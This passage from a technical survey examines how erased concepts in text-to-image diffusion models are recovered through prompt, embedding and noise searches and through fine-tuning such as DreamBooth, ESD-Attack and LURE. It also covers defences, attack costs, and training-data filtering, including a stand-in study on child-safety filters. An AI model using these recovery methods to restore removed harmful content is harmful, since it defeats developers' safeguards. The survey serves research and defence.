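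It also fails for generators in general. A program could replace every prompt naming a parachute with a random prompt that doesn't. The information would fall to zero, and pictures from all other prompts would stay exactly the same. Any unavoidable harm to those pictures must therefore come from building such a rule into shared weights, and the proof would have to show how large that harm is. SCORE's own experiments show only that careless training does harm, since the FID rose from 14.3 to 20.4 without the term that protects other prompts.

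Fu and colleagues also conclude that an erased concept cannot reappear, even in combination with others, "provided concepts are disentangled". But zero information does not guarantee that the concept is absent. A model that drew a parachute for every prompt would meet the condition. So would a model that drew one for 1% of prompts, at the same rate whether or not the prompt mentioned a parachute, and an attacker would use the prompts that worked.

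The proof for combined concepts has a further gap. Suppose half of all prompts name a parachute and, independently, half ask for Van Gogh's style. A model draws a parachute when the prompt contains both or neither. It then draws one half the time whether or not the prompt names it, so the mutual information between naming a parachute and drawing one is zero. But among the Van Gogh prompts, the model draws a parachute exactly when the prompt names one. The proof excludes this case by assuming $P(X|C,C')=P(X|C')$ for the second concept $C'$, which is what it needs to prove. If "disentangled" means that this equation holds, the theorem is true but circular. Real models can violate the equation, as Petsiuk and Saenko showed when they rebuilt an erased zebra from a zebra-shaped cake.

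Their formula for the information that remains is also wrong. They give an upper limit of $\log\frac{1}{1-2e}$, where $e$ is the best classifier's error rate. This limit is infinite at $e=0.5$, where the classifier is guessing and erasure has succeeded, and zero at $e=0$, where every picture reveals the concept.

In practice, rephrased prompts succeeded 2.3% of the time against SCORE, compared with 25.7% against MACE. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that new paraphrases or combined prompts may still bring back traces of an erased concept. The theory covers prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, but not learned embeddings, chosen starting noise or changes to the weights.

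### Erasing an attribute from stored data

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents theorems about perfect erasure, but for a different problem with a similar name. It concerns stored representations, such as the lists of numbers that stand for words or documents. The aim is to transform a representation $X$ into a new one, $Z$, that reveals nothing about an attribute $A$, such as gender, and keeps as much other information as possible.

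Perfect erasure is possible here. If there are finitely many representations, more of them than values of $A$, and no representation occurs with two different values, a transformation with $I(Z;A)=0$ exists. What it can keep is limited by

$$I(Z;X)\le H(X\,|\,A)$$

where $H(X|A)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. Take four equally common words, two male and two female. Identifying a word takes two bits, one of which is its gender. Mapping the first male and first female word to one code, and the other two words to a second code, removes gender completely and keeps the other bit. The limit is reachable here because both groups have the same pattern of frequencies. With unequal patterns, perfect erasure remains possible but costs more.

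The guarantee holds even if the recipient has unlimited computing power, because they get only $Z$. Someone who downloads an image generator gets the network itself and can feed it any input. A developer therefore can't use a proof that gender is missing from a table of numbers to determine whether some input will make a network draw a parachute.

### Guarantees for a limited set of inputs

Other theorems offer a positive guarantee for a restricted attacker. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the concept's direction from the prompt's text embedding, in proportion to how strongly the prompt contains the concept. If the presence of the concept, as the model would draw it, changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of embedding, then with high probability that presence is at most

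$$\lambda\,\big(\xi+\delta\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the subtracted direction, $\delta$ is the error in estimating how strongly the prompt contains the concept, and $\xi$ is the error from treating concepts as subtractable directions. The strength of the guarantee depends on all three, and the guarantee applies only to embeddings that have gone through the subtraction, which someone with the weights can skip.

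*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) aims to certify models after erasure. It first shows that attack success rates are a poor guarantee because they can rise with the number of queries. In models with sexual content erased, attacks on UCE succeeded 0% of the time with 100 queries and 65% with 10,000. For ESD, the rate rose from 0% to 8%, and neither rate had levelled off.

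Their certificate covers a continuous set of embeddings around the concept's name:

$$\{x_c+U\alpha:\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\le r\}$$

where $x_c$ is the embedding of a prompt with the name, the columns of $U$ are directions related to the concept, and $r$ limits the distance. Checking every embedding and every starting noise is intractable, so they sample from the set and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the concept appears, allowing for errors by their classifiers. On average, these limits were 16.2% higher than the usual attack success rates.

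The certified chance that the concept returns is defined as an average over embeddings drawn from the set and over random noise. If 1% of the embeddings always bring the concept back and the rest never do, a certificate of "at most 1%" is correct, but an attacker who finds one of that 1% will always succeed. The certificate does not cover embeddings outside the set or changes to the weights.

### Recovery by changing the weights

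Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, take the attacker's side and offer a theorem that erased concepts are recoverable. They define a function $F(\theta,z)$ that measures the mismatch between a concept's name and the picture encoded by the latent $z$. It is near zero for the original weights $\theta_0$ and higher for the erased weights $\theta_e$. According to the theorem, the following change to the weights, with a matching change to the latent, brings the mismatch back towards zero:

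$$\delta_\theta=H_\theta^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta F(\theta_0,z_0)-\nabla_\theta F(\theta_e,z_e)\big]$$

$H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the weights, and the formula requires it to have an inverse. Sun and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the network is smooth, but smoothness is not enough. For example, if the mismatch were the smooth function $(a+b-1)^2$ of two weights $a$ and $b$, every entry in the matrix would be 2 and it would have no inverse. In large networks, a change in one weight can often offset a change in another in this way. The formula is also a local approximation, so it may fail if the erasure moved the weights far.

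A recovering change obviously exists, since adding $\theta_0-\theta_e$ to the erased weights restores the original model. A developer would care how hard it is to find one without the original weights, but the theorem sets no limit on training steps, examples or computing time.

The experiments do give some indication of how much data and computation retraining takes. Sun and colleagues erased four objects at once (English springers, French horns, golf balls and parachutes), then retrained the erased model for 1,000 steps on three pictures of each, using one consumer graphics card. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the right object.

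| Model | Four erased objects | Four objects after LURE | Six other objects after LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.7 | – | 77.3 (before LURE) |
| UCE | 0.1 | 97.0 | 79.6 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| SPEED | 11.4 | 98.8 | 79.2 |

SPEED is a closed-form method that restricts its edits to directions with little effect on preserved concepts. Recovery was nearly complete for all three, and the other objects were preserved, although recognition of gas pumps fell from 79.2% to between 66% and 70%.

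Restoring several concepts at once is harder than restoring one, because the training updates for different concepts can interfere. LURE adds a penalty that pushes the network's predictions for different concepts apart. In a test with three erased objects, plain joint training restored parachutes in 69.4% of images, English springers in 9.6% and tench in 13.2%. With LURE, the rates were 95.8%, 92.0% and 69.6%.

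Part of this improvement comes from a small classifier that, during generation, rejects latents that don't show the wanted concept. Without this check, recognition of tench fell to 36.2%. As with any fine-tuning, the results are evidence of how much effort it takes to restore a concept, not of whether the erased weights had kept it.

### Costly to erase, but not always cheap to restore

The claim that perfect erasure without side effects is impossible concerns the best model a developer could produce. It does not imply that an attacker can easily undo every erasure. For example, a developer who set every weight to zero would erase parachutes perfectly and destroy everything else. No prompt, embedding or starting noise would bring parachutes back, and anyone without a copy of the old weights would have to train the model again.

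The entanglement bound can also be turned around:

$$\varepsilon\ge 1-\frac{L\gamma}{\kappa}$$

With $L=0.1$, $\kappa=0.8$ and a small amount of damage, $\gamma=2$, the erasure error must be at least 0.75. If the bound held, some prompts would produce a horse about three times in four, but the bound wouldn't show how to find them. If only one prompt in a billion worked, trying prompts at random would take about 160 years at five seconds an image. A search guided by the network's gradients may be far quicker, but how much quicker is known only from experiments.

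In those experiments, Lu and colleagues found that erasures made with gradient ascent and STEREO were hard to undo through the model's inputs. Even if robustness and image quality trade off at the limit, a developer may still be able to improve both in a method that is well short of it. AEGIS, by Li and colleagues, beat ESD on both measures, which is compatible with the entanglement bound because nothing shows that ESD was already as good as the bound allows.

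## Experiments that fine-tune the erased model

Further training may restore an erased concept even when no prompt, embedding or starting noise can. Anyone who has the weights can change them, and many people do so for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model to draw their dog. Researchers have measured how much work it takes to restore an erased concept on purpose and how often one returns unintentionally.

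### Restoring a concept on purpose

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) retrained ESD and UCE versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to bring back ten objects and five artists' styles. One method was DreamBooth, a popular way to personalize image generators. It ties an unusual word to a few reference pictures by lowering the model's denoising error on them. A second loss, on pictures of a general category, limits the damage to the rest of the model.

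Their other method, ESD-Attack, runs ESD's training in reverse. It trains the model towards

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon(c^*)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, $c^*$ is a broader one ("building" for "church") and $\gamma$ sets the strength. ESD subtracts the bracket, and ESD-Attack adds it. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the erased object.

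| Model | Average of ten objects | Parachute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| ESD | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ESD, then DreamBooth | 47.0 | 80.0 |
| ESD, then ESD-Attack | 76.7 | 89.8 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 0.9 |
| UCE, then DreamBooth | 58.3 | 80.0 |
| UCE, then ESD-Attack | 48.8 | 50.8 |

In a timing test on the cassette player with one consumer graphics card, DreamBooth took about four minutes and ESD-Attack took about six. Harmful concepts may need even less training. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful pictures largely restored a model's ability to produce them.

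The near-complete recovery by ESD-Attack is hard to interpret because Liu and Zhang do not make clear which model supplies the predictions in the target. In the earlier two-number example, the original model predicts (1, 2) without a prompt, (3, 1) for "parachute" and (2, 2) for "kite". With "kite" as $c^*$ and $\gamma=1$, the original model gives a target of (4, 1), close to its own prediction for "parachute". The ESD model predicts (−1, 3) for "parachute", so it gives a target of (0, 3), which would reinforce the erasure. The attack's success therefore suggests that the original model supplied the target. If so, the experiment measures how quickly an attacker can copy a concept back from a model they already have.

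DreamBooth doesn't need the original model, but the reference pictures it trains on can themselves teach the erased model the concept. On the ESD models, the average CLIP similarity between generated pictures and descriptions of the erased styles was 0.219 before erasure, 0.093 after it and 0.666 after DreamBooth. The final score is about three times the original model's, so DreamBooth must have done more than restore what was there before. Liu and Zhang did not run the same training on a model that had never seen the concept, so their results, like LURE's, mainly show what recovery requires.

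### Restoring a concept by accident

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that harmless fine-tuning can also undo an erasure, an effect they call concept resurgence. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on pictures of other things, such as trout, bees and roses. The table shows how often, in percent, models produced the erased concept before and after fine-tuning, for six of the seven erasure methods they tested. The "unsafe" column covers hate, harassment, violence and self-harm.

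| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Some of the starting figures, such as those for SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe content, are so high that the erasure had hardly worked. The celebrity test was also demanding. Resurgence grew with the number of erased concepts for ESD, but not for the other methods. For a single character, Iron Man, ESD's rate rose only from 0% to 10%. However, after MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 steps of fine-tuning caused some resurgence.

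Sometimes an erased object appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane. This happened on no more than 0.8% of 2,000 prompts for any method.

UCE was the clear exception. The erased celebrities did not reappear after LoRA fine-tuning, or even when Suriyakumar and colleagues updated all the weights. They suggest that UCE holds because it maps a name directly to a more general concept in the cross-attention weights. However, resistance to harmless training is a poor guide to resistance against an attacker, since deliberate fine-tuning easily reversed UCE. DreamBooth restored objects in 58.3% of images, and LURE restored four erased objects almost completely.

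Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theorem about why resurgence happens. They analyse a linear denoiser that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, where $x_t$ is the noisy picture, and treat the erased concept as a set of directions $\mathcal C$ in which the erasure has made the prediction zero. If $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part of a matrix in those directions, and $P_{\mathcal S}$ does the same for the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights, their bound on the gradient is

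$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\rVert\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S})$$

Here $\gamma$ is meant to measure the overlap between fine-tuning and the erased concept. But the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is zero unless both sets of directions fill the whole space, so the bound guarantees nothing. Calculating the gradient directly gives

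$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_{\mathcal C}$$

which is never zero and doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures at all. In this simple model, training on any picture teaches the network to remove noise in the erased directions again. That shows how unrelated data can undo an erasure, but it cannot explain why UCE resisted.

Other groups have since reported the same effect. According to Li and colleagues, who developed the IVO attack, *The Illusion of Unlearning* by George and colleagues found that erased content returns after harmless fine-tuning on unrelated concepts. Li, Gu and colleagues found that training only on harmless data made some models almost as harmful as they were before the erasure.

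The most recent test is also the closest to ordinary use. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, took models with one concept erased and taught them to draw a particular dog, using four pictures and 200 training steps. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, plain prompts for a gun produced one 24% of the time in models erased with ESD, up from 2%, and 10% of the time with UCE, up from 8%. This recovery is far smaller than in the celebrity test, which erased 100 people, used five times as many training steps and fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities.

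### Erasures meant to survive fine-tuning

ResAlign, the method from Li, Gu and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning during the erasure and penalizes any harm that comes back. It minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal R(\theta)+\beta\,\big[\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}$ falls as the model gets worse at denoising harmful pictures, and $\mathcal R$ penalizes changes in its response to other prompts. The simulated fine-tuning starts from the weights $\theta$ and produces $\theta_{\text{FT}}$.

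To reduce the last term, the program must know how a change in $\theta$ will affect $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. Tracing this through every training step would take too much memory, so ResAlign treats fine-tuning as a compromise between learning the new pictures and staying near the starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\mathcal L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\tfrac12\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

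Suppose the model has one weight and the loss on the new pictures is $\tfrac12 h(\theta'-a)^2$, which is lowest at $a$. The compromise is then $(\theta+ha)/(1+h)$. If $h=0.5$, fine-tuning moves the weight one third of the way to $a$, and two thirds of any change the developer made to $\theta$ remains. ResAlign makes the corresponding calculation for the whole network and repeats it for many simulated datasets and fine-tuning methods.

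The approximation suits brief customization, which leaves the weights close to their starting values, but an attacker can train for longer. Li and colleagues report that ResAlign still works when the fine-tuning data contains harmful pictures and when attacks are adapted to it, but these tests do not establish a limit on what longer training could recover.

Meta-unlearning, from Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, is aimed directly at people who fine-tune on the erased concept. It tries to make relearning slow and to make it damage related abilities that the attacker wants to keep. A model without nudity can still draw skin, for example, which makes nudity easier to relearn. After a simulated fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, the method's added objective is approximately

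$$-\mathcal L(\theta;F)+\tau\,\lVert g_F\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\;g_F\cdot g_R$$

where $g_F$ is the gradient of the denoising error on pictures of the erased concept, $g_R$ is the gradient on pictures that the model should keep, and $\zeta$ is a weight. Reducing the middle term makes $g_F$ small, so each relearning step achieves less. Reducing the last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions. If $g_F=(2,0)$ and $g_R=(-1,1)$, a step of $-0.1\,g_F$ lowers the error on the erased concept by about 0.4 and raises the error on the retained pictures by about 0.2.

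Gao and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmful pictures, cartoon characters and artists' styles. For the characters and styles, they compared images before and after 100 fine-tuning steps. Their objective simulates an attacker who trains only on the erased concept. An obvious countermeasure for the attacker would be to mix ordinary pictures into the training data, because the same updates would then repair the abilities that the defence is designed to destroy.

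SHACE, the method that Li, Xiong and colleagues propose, keeps the erasure out of certain attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. The team fine-tuned the original model on five harmless subjects with three methods and measured how much each head's output changed in direction and strength. They then froze the 30 heads that had changed least and erased the concept with a loss similar to ESD's. They reasoned that fine-tuning an erased model tends to return these heads to their original behaviour, so any erasure stored in them would soon be lost.

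The table gives success rates in percent before and after the DreamBooth training on dog images. Co-Erasing is an erasure method that uses images as well as text.

| Method | Gun, plain prompts | Gun, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, plain prompts | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 44 → 50 | 76 → 91 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 2 → 30 | 12 → 77 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 12 → 14 | 38 → 38 |
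| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 6 | 14 → 26 |

SHACE had the lowest rates after fine-tuning, although ResAlign's nudity rate changed less. The nudity rates are probably too high for every method, because the detector also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies. SHACE's rates stayed low after 600 training steps, and with two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads. The SHACE model also learned the dog about as well as the original model did, so SHACE does not work by preventing customization.

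A comparison with other sets of heads casts doubt on the explanation. With no heads frozen, the rate for plain gun prompts rose from 0% to 34% after the dog training. It rose to only 6% with the 30 most stable heads frozen, but freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones kept it to 4%. Freezing the stable heads worked better against UnlearnDiffAtk, with a rate of 16% compared with 42% for the random heads and 38% for the least stable, but most of that lead existed before the dog training. Freezing some heads clearly helps, but it is much less certain that choosing stable ones helps the erasure survive fine-tuning.

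Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE offers no general guarantee against someone who trains the model on the erased concept itself. After fine-tuning, they attacked the model only with prompts and did not test whether a learned embedding or a chosen starting noise would recover the gun.

Two other defences target deliberate retraining. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, by Pan, Gao and colleagues, uses the tendency of networks to forget old material when they learn something new. The ResAlign team found that this defence improved only slightly on ordinary erasure and noticeably harmed other images. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a relearning attack, DiMRA, which reverses erasures made by fine-tuning, and a defence, DiMUM, which resists DiMRA better. Like several defences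 against prompt search, DiMUM was tested against an attack from the same team, which is only a first test.

### What each attack costs

Fine-tuning has a practical advantage over most searches, because the attacker does the work once and can then use ordinary prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk needs a separate search for each prompt, so *To Generate or Not?* (2023), which introduced it, measures computing time per prompt. The table compares the four approaches, using figures from the experiments described so far.

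| | Prompt search | Embedding search | Starting-noise search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | erased weights (text encoder alone for Ring-A-Bell) | erased weights | erased weights | erased weights |
| Example pictures | one for UnlearnDiffAtk, none for Prompting4Debugging | 6 to 30 | usually one | as few as three per object |
| Computing | 10 to 15 minutes per prompt for UnlearnDiffAtk | 1,000 to 5,000 training steps | about 6 to 14 search steps for IVO, 1,250 for TINA | 4 to 7 minutes for one object |
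| Does one effort serve many images? | usually not | yes | sometimes for IVO; inversion reproduces one picture | yes |
| Is the original model needed? | only for Prompting4Debugging | no | IVO needs it or a stand-in; inversion does not | not for DreamBooth |

The times come from different laboratories and hardware, so only large differences matter. For 100 different prompts on an ESD model, separate UnlearnDiffAtk searches would take about 17 hours, at about ten minutes each. DreamBooth would take about four minutes, plus eight minutes to generate 100 images at five seconds each. If only half the images showed the concept, generating twice as many would bring the total to about 20 minutes.

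Embedding search comes closer to matching fine-tuning, since one learned word also works in many prompts. IVO needs few search steps and about 15 gigabytes of memory, so it also runs on a consumer graphics card. But for someone who already has the weights and a few pictures, none of these searches is clearly an easier way around an ESD or UCE erasure than fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether the same holds for stronger erasures. Liu and Zhang's recovery tests covered only ESD and UCE, and LURE's added RECE and SPEED. Neither set of tests included STEREO or VisualErase, which resist searches much better, so retraining those models could take more resources.

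### What a search adds for someone who has the original

One objection to many attacks is that they give the attacker nothing new. If parachutes have been erased from a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, anyone who wants a picture of one can download the original model and generate it, so they don't need an attack that uses the original as a guide. An inversion attack also adds nothing if it only reproduces a picture the attacker already has.

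IVO can use another erased model as its guide in place of the original model, but its success depends on which one. Averaged over three target models, IVO succeeded in 96% of attempts with an ESD model as the guide and 45% with a STEREO model. By default, IVO also uses the original model to invert the reference picture, and these tests may have kept that step. The guides were also erased copies of the same Stable Diffusion model, so the tests do not show that an unrelated public generator would work.

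Another reply is that a search may need to succeed only once. Someone with the original model and technical skill could find an embedding or a starting noise and publish it for people who have neither. A learned word, for example, is a small file that anyone can load. But fine-tuning has the same advantage, because someone who has retrained the model can just as easily share the result as a LoRA file.

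The objection also depends on the original model being public. Nearly all the originals in these experiments are, because researchers need them to measure what the erasure removed. But a developer could erase a concept before the first release and never publish the earlier weights. Attackers then couldn't download the original, and attacks that rely on it would fail or need a substitute. Experiments on Stable Diffusion can indicate how well an attack would work against such a release, provided that the attack uses only what an outsider would have. Concept Inversion and DreamBooth meet that condition because they need only the erased weights and some pictures of the concept, which are easy to find for a concept like parachutes.

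## Experiments that train models without the concept

If a developer leaves a concept out of the training data instead of erasing it later, the model has no leftover ability to generate it that an attacker could recover. The attacker has to supply the concept or build it from other things the model learned.

### Early image models trained on filtered data

In 2021, OpenAI trained a small text-to-image model for release after removing pictures of people, violent images and some hate symbols from the training data (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, *GLIDE*, 2021). According to OpenAI's *model card*, about 67 million image-caption pairs remained out of several hundred million. The team attacked the model with adversarial prompts and found no recognizable images of humans in its outputs.

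The team then added a simple form of inference-time optimization, using a public program in which CLIP, whose training data included images of people, steered the filtered model towards pictures that matched the prompt. Together, the two models produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery. However, the pictures were about as good when the same CLIP model steered a public generator trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This suggests that CLIP supplied much of what the filtered model lacked.

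LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets, later fine-tuned the released model on roughly 30 million more samples. For a further version, LAION used about 2.5 million captioned pictures and compared the result with OpenAI's model on a caption about people walking with umbrellas, but it showed only pictures and no measurements. The 30 million samples are also nearly half the number OpenAI used for the filtered model, so the project provides little evidence about how few would be enough.

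Filtering also changed images it was not meant to affect. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two versions of GLIDE trained with the same settings, one of them on data filtered to remove sexual and violent images. The filtered version generally produced less of both, but for the prompt "a ceo" it generated almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

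To correct this, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied the picture's training loss by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{filtered}\,|\,x)}$$

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 for "unfiltered", the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This weighting brought both changes in word frequency down to about 1%. But the weights apply only to pictures still in the dataset, so they cannot restore a harmless concept that the filter has removed completely.

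OpenAI deliberately set its filters to remove too much data, because it is easier to add a concept to a model later than to remove one it has already learned. With an open-weight model, this also helps attackers, because anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing concept.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, the best-known open-weight example, removed training pictures that an automatic classifier rated as likely to be explicit. Creţu and colleagues report that later work, including Gandikota and colleagues' paper on ESD, found that the models could still generate sexually explicit content. They add that such failures are hard to explain because developers hadn't defined exactly what the filter should remove. The filter may have missed some explicit pictures, or the models may have combined other things they had learned.

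### Combining concepts that never appeared together

A text-to-image model can draw things that none of its training pictures show. For example, a model trained on photographs of parachutes and paintings by Van Gogh, but no parachute in Van Gogh's style, may still draw one by combining what it learned from separate pictures. Petsiuk and Saenko used the same property to rebuild an erased zebra from a zebra-shaped cake. To prevent a combination of two concepts, the developer therefore has to remove all pictures of at least one of them, not just the pictures that show both.

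Image generators cannot always combine concepts in unusual ways. OpenAI's full GLIDE model, with 3.5 billion parameters, failed on "a car with triangular wheels" and "a mouse hunting a lion". Nichol and colleagues also compared two small models of the same size and found that the one trained on unfiltered data was much better at combining unusual concepts, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Filtering may therefore weaken composition in general, although the filtered model also trained on far fewer images.

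United States law defines child sexual abuse material by two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned each element from separate, legal pictures might combine them, so removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough to prevent AI-generated abuse material. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. According to Creţu and colleagues, nobody had tested whether removing these pictures works. They chose to filter out children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct.

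### A security game with a harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues measure protection with a game, as cryptographers do. An adversary consists of a way of changing the weights, $T$, a distribution of prompts, $P$, and a distribution of starting noises, $Z$. One round has four steps:

1. The adversary adapts the model $M$ to get $M'=T(M)$. Someone who only writes prompts leaves it unchanged.
2. The adversary draws a prompt $p$ and a starting noise $z$.
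3. The adapted model generates the picture $x=M'(p,z)$.
4. A judge labels the picture, and the adversary wins if it has the wanted properties.

The earlier formula for repeated tries converts the chance of winning one round into the number of tries an adversary needs. Nobody can check every prompt and starting noise, so the game measures protection only against strategies that someone has tried.

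Experiments on the real material would be unethical and illegal, so the team used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The glasses replace the second concept because they can also change how recognizable a person is. The filter removes children from the training data but leaves glasses, so the model has to combine a concept it should not have learned with one it has.

The first obstacle was finding the images of children to remove. The team tested more than 20 detection methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about an image, and keyword searches of captions. On 10,000 hand-labelled images from the public CC3M dataset, the best method based on captions alone found 58.8% of the images of children, and one based on images alone found 87.9%. The best method overall used both and found 93.9%, but it also flagged 35.0% of the images without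 children. In a dataset of billions of images, it would still miss millions of images of children.

The team then trained models on two datasets, with and without the filter. As is standard, they trained the denoising network from scratch and reused the existing text encoder and autoencoder. Each pair of models started from the same weights and received its data in the same order, so that filtering was the main difference between them. Labeling LAION-Face, a larger dataset of pictures with human faces, with the best detector would have cost about $23,400 and taken an estimated 33 years at one image at a time, so the team used the CC3M filter on that dataset too.

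People recruited online used a seven-point scale to rate how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Child images that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Other images removed by mistake | 35.0% | 18.1% |
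| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Tries for a 95% chance of success, handwritten prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Tries for a 95% chance of success, automated prompt search | 9 | 7 |

Filtering made success significantly less likely, but the number of tries needed stayed small. Needing 12 tries corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per picture. Raters also judged the children in filtered models' pictures to be seven to eight years older on average than those in unfiltered models' pictures, a difference that the number of tries does not measure.

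After the team fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, the CC3M model needed one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra tries. The age difference fell to about three years. Filtering made no significant difference when the team personalized models to draw a specific individual. The team concludes that current filters offer "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

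The team expects prompting to be even easier with commercial models, because a larger dataset leaves more child images behind. The lower numbers for LAION-Face fit that prediction, but the filter also missed twice the share of child images there, and every picture in that dataset contains a face, so comparing the two datasets does not isolate the effect of size. The stand-in is also limited because the target pictures all show faces, and combining children with glasses may be easier or harder for a model than combining them with anything else. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check this.

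### Damage to related concepts

Filtering out pictures of children can also remove pictures of playgrounds, parents and toys. The team prompted the models for "playground", "woman" and "mother" 50 times each and had people rate the results. Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate for models trained on LAION-Face but not for those trained on CC3M, probably because more than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained.

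Filtering did not make mothers harder to generate, and in some cases made them easier, perhaps because pictures of a mother without children are simpler to learn. But the generated mothers looked older, and the filtered LAION-Face model more often drew women and mothers as paintings or in other stylized forms. General image-quality scores hardly changed, and on four sets of captions, all but two of the changes were too small to be statistically significant.

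False alarms were only one cause of these changes. The team trained another pair of models on data from filters that removed fewer pictures by mistake. With the new LAION-Face filter, mothers no longer looked older and women were no longer more stylized. With the new CC3M filter, however, the model produced fewer playgrounds and more stylized mothers, which had not happened with the first filter.

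### A concept newer than the model

All these results come from filters that missed some pictures. To test what a perfect filter could do, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been released about three months earlier, so no part of the model can have been trained on it.

The team prompted the model with Sprigatito's name and with 20 written descriptions, five times each, and never got the character. They then fine-tuned the denoising network with LoRA on 200 pictures from a search engine. After that, the model drew Sprigatito and could also add glasses, although the team had fine-tuned it only to draw the character.

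The name might have helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for "small cat", so the team repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled. When they fine-tuned only the denoising network, the model could draw the character and place it in a forest, but could not reliably add glasses. When they also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 of 100 pictures showed the character with glasses, compared with 87 of 100 for the unscrambled name.

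One member of the team judged these pictures, and a cartoon cat is an easy test because the model could already generate cats and cartoons. Even so, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can succeed when there is no stored concept to recover, which supports the earlier caution about DreamBooth and LURE.

However, no prompt in the experiment made a model that was never trained on Sprigatito generate the character, whereas searches for new prompts often brought concepts back from erased models. The experiment did not test learned embeddings or chosen starting noise. Searching for an embedding or starting noise that produces Sprigatito from the same model would provide the never-trained control missing from the tests of TINA+.

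### Filtering in language models

Reported results are much better for text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove documents about biology with possible military or terrorist uses. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a classifier then checked some of them. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The team tested the models on questions about related knowledge that is not itself dangerous. They also found no loss of unrelated abilities.

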